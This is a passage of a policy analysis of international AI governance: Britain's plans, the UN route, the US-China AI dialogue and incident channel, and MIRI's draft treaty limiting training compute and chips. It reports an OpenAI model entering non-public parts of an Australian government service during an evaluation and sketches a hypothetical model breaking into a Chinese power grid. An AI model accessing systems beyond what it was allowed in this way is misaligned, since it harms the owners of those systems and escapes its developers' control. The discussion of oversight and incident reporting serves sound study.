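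Britain has not yet put these principles into domestic law. It intends to seek international agreement first and introduce an AI bill afterwards, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order avoids driving developers abroad with rules that only Britain enforces. It also means Britain will ask other countries to accept obligations it hasn't imposed on companies at home.

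Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have replied officially in the first few days. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and warnings from technology companies. Burnham has tried to make the plan easier for the White House to accept. He told MPs that "guardrails" was President Trump's word, and that using it meant everyone was "talking the same language".

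Beijing has some reason to doubt that Britain is an impartial mediator. In early November, after a British agency called China Britain's most sophisticated cyber challenge, the Chinese foreign ministry complained that such claims would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance". The ministry added that new rules on AI and cybersecurity should come from the UN (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). China could still accept the first guardrail fairly easily, since its own governance initiative already calls for human control, but it would find it harder to accept foreign experts inside DeepSeek.

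According to Enikos, Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis. Brown's London summit in April 2009 led to the Financial Stability Board. But every government at that summit was already dealing with damage from the crisis, and none gained from another country's failing banks. In AI, the leading power thinks it is winning, and the harm Burnham most wants to prevent has not happened yet. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Britain will therefore start with the smaller aim of seeking agreement on technical standards like these.

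### What a universal forum can add

The best argument for the UN is that it includes the countries that other arrangements leave out. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries outside existing international initiatives on AI governance. More than 150 countries lack the computing centres that AI work requires, while American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI. Those countries would live with the effects of frontier AI without any say over it. They would also have more reason to enforce rules they had helped to write, such as by refusing to host a data centre for a company evading limits at home.

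However, a large majority can't replace the support of the countries that own the technology. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons. All nine states that have such weapons stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty since. An AI treaty that passed the Assembly by the same margin as the scientific panel could easily do likewise, binding Kenya and Brazil, which can't afford the training runs it would limit, while leaving OpenAI unaffected.

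The Security Council has sometimes agreed on binding rules, usually when they restricted parties other than its permanent members. Resolution 1540, passed unanimously in 2004, requires every state to prevent terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. All five permanent members could support it because it did not restrict their own arsenals. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons closely resembles it, and is probably the most that the Council could make binding in the near future. Even that ban would raise the question of whether a state may let its companies publish open-weight models that could help non-state groups acquire such weapons.

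Setting up inspections faces the same obstacle. The UN has no AI inspectors, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a mandate to recruit them. The Security Council created an inspectorate for Iraq in 1991, but Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto. Inspections in California or Hangzhou would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments, so they would require an agreement between the two or a treaty that both had ratified.

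Most defenders of the UN route expect something more modest from it. Camelli and de Mooij concede that smaller clubs can move faster on technical standards, but they value the UN as the one place where countries can discuss safety, fairness and sovereignty together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is an encouraging precedent for a shared body of evidence. It published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. Bengio's common definition of an AI incident would be a practical start, since a Chinese warning is of little use to the United States if the two countries classify the same event differently.

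China is the UN's strongest supporter among the countries that build frontier AI. Its foreign ministry repeated in September that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the UN should be the "main channel" (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Two weeks later, a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant China had moved toward the American approach. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, restated the UN's role and defended the direct talks as "an important pathway" for AI development and part of a stable relationship with the United States (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)).

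## The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Since then their presidents have agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, that the two governments should hold a regular dialogue on AI, and that they need a channel to report AI incidents to each other. By early December 2026 neither government had explained publicly how that channel would work. But the Trump administration accepts these talks, which involve only the two countries that build frontier AI, even though it rejects most larger forums.

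### Geneva and Lima

The first meeting, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, followed an understanding that President Biden and Xi Jinping reached in San Francisco six months earlier. It produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In separate accounts, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

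The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, and the agencies that regulate AI had a supporting role. Geopolitechs concludes that Washington wanted to manage the risks of a technology, while Beijing treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. Each side also brought a complaint that one day of talks could not settle. The Americans objected to misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chip sales.

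At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the two countries' leaders had not formally done before. Neither country had to give up much, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch missiles. The promise also leaves room for AI to influence the decision. An AI system could still read the radar data, conclude that an attack was coming and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might do little more than approve it. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that the promise is being kept.

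The Geneva talks never had a second round. It did not reach the agenda after Trump took office in January 2025, and *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, described the mechanism as "effectively at a standstill". For more than a year, the two governments argued mostly about chips.

### Beijing, New York and Washington

A jump in what American models could do seems to have helped restart the talks. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited Anthropic's Mythos model when he told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol of best practices that would keep such models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The Fudan researchers thought this focus made the subject easier for both sides to discuss, because it moved the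 discussion from military rivalry to a shared threat. They were warier of Bessent's remark that the United States would put its own values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world".

Trump was less committed. He told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, and then that "we want to have some guardrails". China's Foreign Ministry announced on May 19 that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, but the White House had not yet formally announced it.

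Each side has explained the other's interest as a sign of weakness. Bessent said China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. In the summer, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after 28 countries joined China in founding WAICO. Each government can use its side's explanation to present talks with its main rival as a success, so these explanations are poor evidence of why either one agreed.

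The first session under Trump took place in New York on September 20, as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end, despite its headline. China's Commerce Ministry later called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed it in Geneva. The next day Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a communication line for AI incidents and would meet again in Shenzhen in November. According to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, he listed AI agents that escape control among the main risks.

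Economic officials had taken over the talks from the diplomats and security officials who led them in 2024. The Fudan researchers attribute this partly to David Sacks's departure as White House AI adviser in March, and partly to the trade teams already discussing AI. It helps that Bessent and He meet often and have their presidents' attention, but a quarrel over tariffs could halt the AI talks too, and neither man's staff tests models or runs a military command.

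Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced the formal agreement. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately wrote that the AI dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

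### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. China's State Council published its account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article, quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | State Council |
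|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on establishing it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

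Apart from the name, the passages match almost sentence for sentence. After Geneva, the two sides had described the talks differently, so the close match suggests that officials negotiated this wording. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that both governments count the New York session as an earlier exchange. The American deadline is slightly looser, since a meeting in October would also have met it.

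The United States and China disagree about what to call the technology, though perhaps only in a small way. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. Since September the US government has used its term for AI in general, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But "superintelligence" usually has a much narrower meaning, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure of an ordinary model could argue that the American text did not cover that model.

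Neither text defines an incident or commits its government to send a warning. The two sides agreed only to set up a channel for sending one.

### What each side wanted from the November exchange

Bessent set out the American agenda on November 10, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Straits Times story, reports that under his agenda the two governments would compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", and would have a direct channel for serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries differ on AI.

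This agenda is wider than the one he described in May because testing before release applies to the developers themselves. The May agenda was mostly about keeping models from criminals and terrorists. Testing is a delicate subject for an administration that opposes new AI regulators, but the two governments can exchange testing methods without obliging anyone to use them. Gilad Abiri went further in a Caixin article on November 24, arguing that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

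Beijing published no comparable list. The most detailed Chinese account comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, in an article that 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reposted. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told it that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. The article then suggests three:

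- **Grading risks.** The two sides would settle what counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting incidents.** They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.
- **Widening the discussion.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a voice.

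These suggestions are partly the account's own, so they show what Beijing was willing to air rather than what its negotiators proposed. Even so, they are more concrete about the incident channel than anything Washington has published. The demand for consequences when a government fails to report stands out because it would make reporting an obligation. The third suggestion points toward the wider governance that Kratsios had ruled out.

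Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could go first because federal cooperation might be slow. California already requires its developers to report incidents to the state, but it cannot conduct foreign policy, so any warning to the Chinese government would still have to come from the federal government.

Two Chinese ministries had also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly because of the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Such controls could complicate the dialogue if they covered the technical details needed for a useful warning.

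### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

The two governments described the AI part of the meeting differently. In the Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). That account does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any new commitment on AI.

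Bessent went much further the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Xi did agree, this would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two versions set different standards. A system that shoots down incoming drones without human approval would break a rule about all military decisions but could be acceptable under a rule about major actions. The claim is hard to treat as a settled agreement without a published text or a Chinese confirmation more specific than Xi's general remark. The same caution applies to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*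 (2026), whose headline claim appears in neither the Chinese account nor the report of Bessent's interview.

It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen meeting as a step forward for the dialogue, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the exchange. As of November 17 the governments had announced no separate date, and a week later a Caixin photo caption still described the next dialogue as set for November. By early December they appear not to have announced a session, a list of participants or an agreed text.

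The Board of Trade, which the leaders created after their May summit, held its first meeting by video on November 13. China's Commerce Ministry publicised the meeting and said a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both governments had reason to publicise a similar meeting on AI if one had gone well, though officials sometimes keep early technical talks quiet.

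Vladimir Putin joined the two presidents for a summit the same day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI, and the three leaders set no timetable. Trump also repeated his opposition to global AI regulation at the APEC meeting. He and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

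### A channel without instructions

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison is useful partly because the hotline also began without detailed rules. The two governments set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree until 1971 on what each had to report at once. That agreement covered any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. It also required the country whose weapon was involved to try to make it harmless. The United States and China do not yet have a similar agreement for the AI channel.

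EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the alert channel, what would be reportable, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel but has no obvious reason to operate it. CAISI understands the models, and the State Department already runs a round-the-clock centre for nuclear notifications. In China, the Foreign Ministry, the internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security could all claim the job. The choice would affect how each side reads a message, since an intelligence service would probably treat a warning first as intelligence.

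A channel also works only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. Chinese officials may think silence puts pressure on the other side, whereas American officials usually want to talk at once. Requiring the receiver to acknowledge every message within, say, 30 minutes would help more than better equipment.

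The threshold for reporting is harder to settle. In New York the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, but nobody may know in the first hours whether an incident does. Bessent spoke of incidents involving a government's own models, and it is unclear whether that includes open-weight models that others have downloaded. If a gang in a third country uses a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack American hospitals, Beijing may know nothing about it and see no reason to report it, while Washington may see it as an attack involving a Chinese model. Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

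How quickly one government can tell the other about an incident depends on domestic law, because a government can only pass on what it knows. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules give network operators a few hours at most to report a serious cyber incident. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could therefore learn of the break-in well before Washington learned that the model was responsible.

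### One incident, hour by hour

Such an incident might begin like one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records of individual patients. Australia is an American ally, and the matter did not become a security crisis.

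Suppose a similar model, on a similar exercise, instead enters the network of a power company in Guangdong. It copies a map of the company's substations but damages nothing. The developer notices after eight hours and stops the exercise.

The first decision is whether this counts as an incident. If an incident is defined as harm, there is nothing to report, and the developer's lawyers may well say so, but the case is serious if the definition is a model acting outside its makers' control. In this scenario, the developer tells the US government at hour 12, and officials from several agencies argue about the definition until hour 30.

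In the meantime, the power company finds the intruder at hour 10 and traces it to an American cloud provider. The American message reaches Beijing at hour 30, saying that an AI system entered a Chinese network by accident and that the developer has stopped it. By then Beijing has known about the break-in for most of a day. An honest government would send this message, but so would one whose spies had just been caught, so it looks like an excuse. At hour nine it would have been good evidence of honesty, because a spy has no reason to reveal a break-in that nobody has noticed.

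Washington could make the message more convincing by adding details such as how the model got in and which machines it touched. But those details would show Beijing what an unreleased American model can do, and they might expose a method that American intelligence uses elsewhere. Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That is sensible for routine meetings, but in this case the Chinese engineers most need the sensitive details, because without them they cannot rule out that a copy of the model is still running in the grid.

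The most dangerous gap is that nobody has agreed on what the receiver of a warning, in this case Beijing, should do next. A Chinese military cyber unit might break into the American cloud provider to shut down the servers the intrusion came from. American defenders would then find Chinese military hackers inside a major data centre, and they might not know about the power company. Christopher LaRoche has warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Here both sides would make that mistake while believing they were defending themselves.

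A page of agreed terms would remove much of the danger. It could require notice whenever a model enters the other country's infrastructure without authorisation, even if it does no harm. The first notice could be due within an hour of the government learning of the incident, even if the notice is incomplete, and would list the network addresses to block. The receiver would acknowledge it and stay out of the sender's networks for a day while engineers from both countries talked. None of this needs inspectors or a new institution, but the United States would have to make its developers report such cases within hours.

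Terms like these could also help a government that was spying on purpose, because it could blame a runaway model and use the day of restraint to hide the evidence. Beijing would probably ask for the developer's logs before it agreed to wait, but an American company would be reluctant to give Chinese officials a detailed record of how its newest model works.

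## A draft treaty to stop the race to superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would stop anyone from training more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The draft has fifteen articles and sets a number or a deadline for most duties, whereas the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 still has no public rules. Scher and colleagues call the numbers guesses and expect governments would split the contents among several treaties, as they did for nuclear weapons. They also concede the political will does not exist yet, and an appendix sketches six stages through which governments might reach an agreement.

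Under Article I, members would neither build superintelligence nor let anyone in their territory build it. They would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the other articles limit what inspectors can observe in advance: the computing used in a training run, the chips in a building and the research people do.

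### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first only the United States and China would sit on it. It would set policy and the budget, and both governments would have to approve every decision to act. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and update definitions, subject to a veto by either Council member. In an emergency the body's director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

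Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote unless the Council added them as members. The Council could also invite them to its discussions. An amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the Council agreed to it, so the United States and China could change the obligations of Kenya or Japan. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where power over AI lies, and that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer governments must consent to a change.

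A rival proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* (2026), would put frontier computing under an international organisation with decision-making modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. That community, founded in 1952, had a High Authority that could bind six countries by majority vote. Such a body could act against the wishes of one large member, which would benefit the other members but give the large one a reason to stay out.

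The consensus rule matters most for inspections. The draft takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft instead requires the Council's consensus for an inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Each would presumably also have to consent to any finding that it had broken the agreement.

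The Council could not act as a court between its two main members. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, and each would judge the other's compliance with help from its own intelligence services. The United States and Russia monitored each other in much the same way under New START, but the draft treaty would be harder to enforce this way because software is easier to hide than missiles.

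### The limits on training

Article IV sets limits according to the total FLOP in a training run.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Before a training run in the middle band, a government would give the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only methods on an approved list, largely methods known before the agreement. The body could also ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the copies looked worrying. An American developer would therefore have to let a Chinese official examine its training code, and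 a developer in Hangzhou would have to let an American official do the same.

People could keep using any model that already existed. A ban on using them would not work, because developers have published the weights of many of these models. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. The technical body could also exempt specialised work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

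Limits on capability would make more sense than limits on FLOP, but developers only learn what a model can do after they have trained it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP limits are a weak substitute. Nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence, and the post calls its choice of 10²⁴ FLOP "a gamble" that this amount is not enough with the methods available when the agreement starts. A training run of that size cost around a million dollars when the post was written.

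The limit is far below what developers use now. It is a quarter of the compute estimated for DeepSeek-R1 and a five-hundredth of that estimated for Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI could document. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum post, guesses that a 2026 frontier model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 would use 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,300 times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI projects that about 30 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

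Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below the size of existing fleets and made the naval powers scrap dozens of ships. Their own draft would instead leave existing large models in service and allow new ones only if they are small. For some years, the best general-purpose AI would probably be whatever existed when the agreement began. However, size is only a rough guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which took less computing to train.

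### Sixteen chips

Article V would require any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept at a site the government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if fast links joined them.

The number 16 comes from the training limits. In the 8-bit arithmetic that developers increasingly use, an H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so sixteen of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The time they would need to reach each threshold is

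10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds, or about a week;

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold easily but would need years to reach the upper one. At the slower speed assumed for DeepSeek-R1 earlier, 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, reaching the two thresholds would take 18 days and five years. At the faster speed, a hundred such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ operations in a week, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into training a single model across scattered sites.

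Declared sites pose the opposite problem, because they could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours. The largest data centre in late 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's in a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so that site could have reached 10²⁴ in under four hours. Counting the chips there would not help unless inspectors also knew, almost continuously, what the chips were doing. If the technical body could not establish what they were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

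Governments would have 120 days from the start of the agreement to find all their covered clusters and submit a register listing the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips, though a small company might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

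Article VI covers new chips, which monitors would track from the factory to a declared site. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both Council members. Non-members would normally get neither. For China, these rules would be a large change from the current American controls. The Council could also cap annual production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile them, leave the treaty and race ahead.

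### Why research comes under the treaty

A fixed limit on FLOP weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would then need, after three years,

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

Sixteen chips could do that in 27 days instead of two years. After a little more than four years, the same model would need less than 10²² FLOP, so its maker would not have to report it. The authorities could monitor smaller and smaller clusters, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

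The decline may be much faster than threefold. That estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes later stages of training and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the same team a month after the draft came out, covers models from 2023 to 2025. It found a decline of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages, and expected about 20-fold over the following year.

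| Yearly fall in computing needed | Needed after one year, if 10²⁴ now | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10²³ | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²² | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

These rates also affect what the agreement would permit on its first day. MIRI imagined it starting one to two years after publication. If progress ran at 20-fold a year for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would do what took 4 × 10²⁶ when MIRI wrote the draft. That is nearly the size of Grok 4's training run, so the limit would allow something close to the 2025 frontier. The higher rates measure how little compute followers need to match a level that someone else has already reached, so they may overstate what a small run could do. Negotiators would still have to work out the limit again, and would probably set it lower.

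Article VIII therefore restricts research itself. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across undeclared sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each line of work as either banned or controlled, and controlled work would have to be open to monitoring. Members could not fund, host, teach, publish or share banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

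Another reason for these restrictions is that progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of steady improvement at threefold a year. Someone might also find a quite different way of building AI that needed few chips, and most of the treaty's machinery would then be aimed at the wrong thing.

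A research ban is less certain to hold the thresholds in place. Epoch AI suspects that most recent gains came from better training data rather than better algorithms. The draft controls methods of selecting and generating data, but a firm that pays mathematicians to write out solutions is not obviously doing research, and an official would find it hard to say when it had crossed into banned research. Epoch AI also discusses a finding that favours the treaty. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If improvements help mainly in large runs, a cap on the size of runs would slow progress in methods too. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so extending this pattern to runs a million times larger is a hopeful guess.

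Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses more computing each time someone runs the model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this could "derail" governance based on training thresholds. During a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla tested the idea in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). On a set of hard science questions, models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP matched models trained with ten times as much, but produced about fourteen times as much text. The gains from working longer also levelled off, and the models with more training stayed ahead at every budget.

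So longer working time makes the thresholds less effective but not useless. Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about existing models writing training data for new ones. The cost of running models to a given standard fell about 73-fold a year, so such data is becoming very cheap. Under the draft's definition of a training run, the computing an old model uses to write this data would not appear to count toward the new model's limit.

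### Disputes and withdrawal

A member that suspected another of cheating would notify it, and the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the matter would go to the Council. If the Council called for an inspection, the accused would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. The Council could respond to a breach with extra monitoring, a demand to give up chips, a call for sanctions or a recommendation to use force.

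These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but a data centre could breach the limit sooner. Ten thousand H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, before the accused had to acknowledge the complaint. The same chips would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so although the procedure couldn't prevent a breach of the limit, it might well stop a run on the scale of today's frontier. That is a good argument for setting the limit far below the level anyone thinks dangerous, since the gap gives the other members time to react.

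A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or destroy its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the other members' supervision. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT with its reactor and plutonium intact. But a government that left because it wanted superintelligence would be very unlikely to spend a year dismantling the means to build it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention stronger measures that negotiators could add, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

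### The use of force

Article XII, on "Protective Actions", would back all these rules with force. If a member had credible evidence that any state or company was working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or was about to, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or bomb the data centre. It should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless there was too little time. Its action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not annex territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate or treat such an attack as aggression.

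The member would make this decision alone. The Council would review the action afterwards and could censure it, but if censure required consensus, the United States or China could block censure of its own actions.

Scher and colleagues base the clause on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which is a weak basis. The Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Many governments also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that is still developing. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop a future weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

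The clause might carry more legal weight between members, because each would have consented in advance, though lawyers disagree about how far a treaty can waive the ban on force. It would not legally justify action against non-members, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never joined it. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that powerful states take such actions, but they do not establish that the actions are legal.

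The trigger is also looser than the talk of human extinction suggests. Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. This presumption would cover a company in a non-member state that spent $2 million on a model half the size of DeepSeek-R1. The requirement that force be proportionate and a last resort should stop a responsible government from bombing the company, but a less responsible one could cite the treaty to justify an attack motivated by another dispute.

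Scher and colleagues reply that states would act against such a threat whatever a treaty contained. They think it is better to spell out the conditions, because a rival that knows the consequences is less likely to start and written limits make abuse easier to identify. This is reasonable, but the deterrent would work mainly on weaker countries, since an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could begin a nuclear war. The agreement exists mostly to restrain those two countries.

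In a later post on non-members, MIRI relies more on restricting chips than on bombing. A coalition of the United States, China and their main partners would control nearly the whole supply of AI chips, so the stock outside it would shrink. Poorer countries that joined would get technical help and access to the coalition's computers, while countries that stayed out could face import bans on their AI services. MIRI says the plan could fail if a state thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Other governments, unsure they could stop it, might then leave the agreement and join the race.

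### Taiwan

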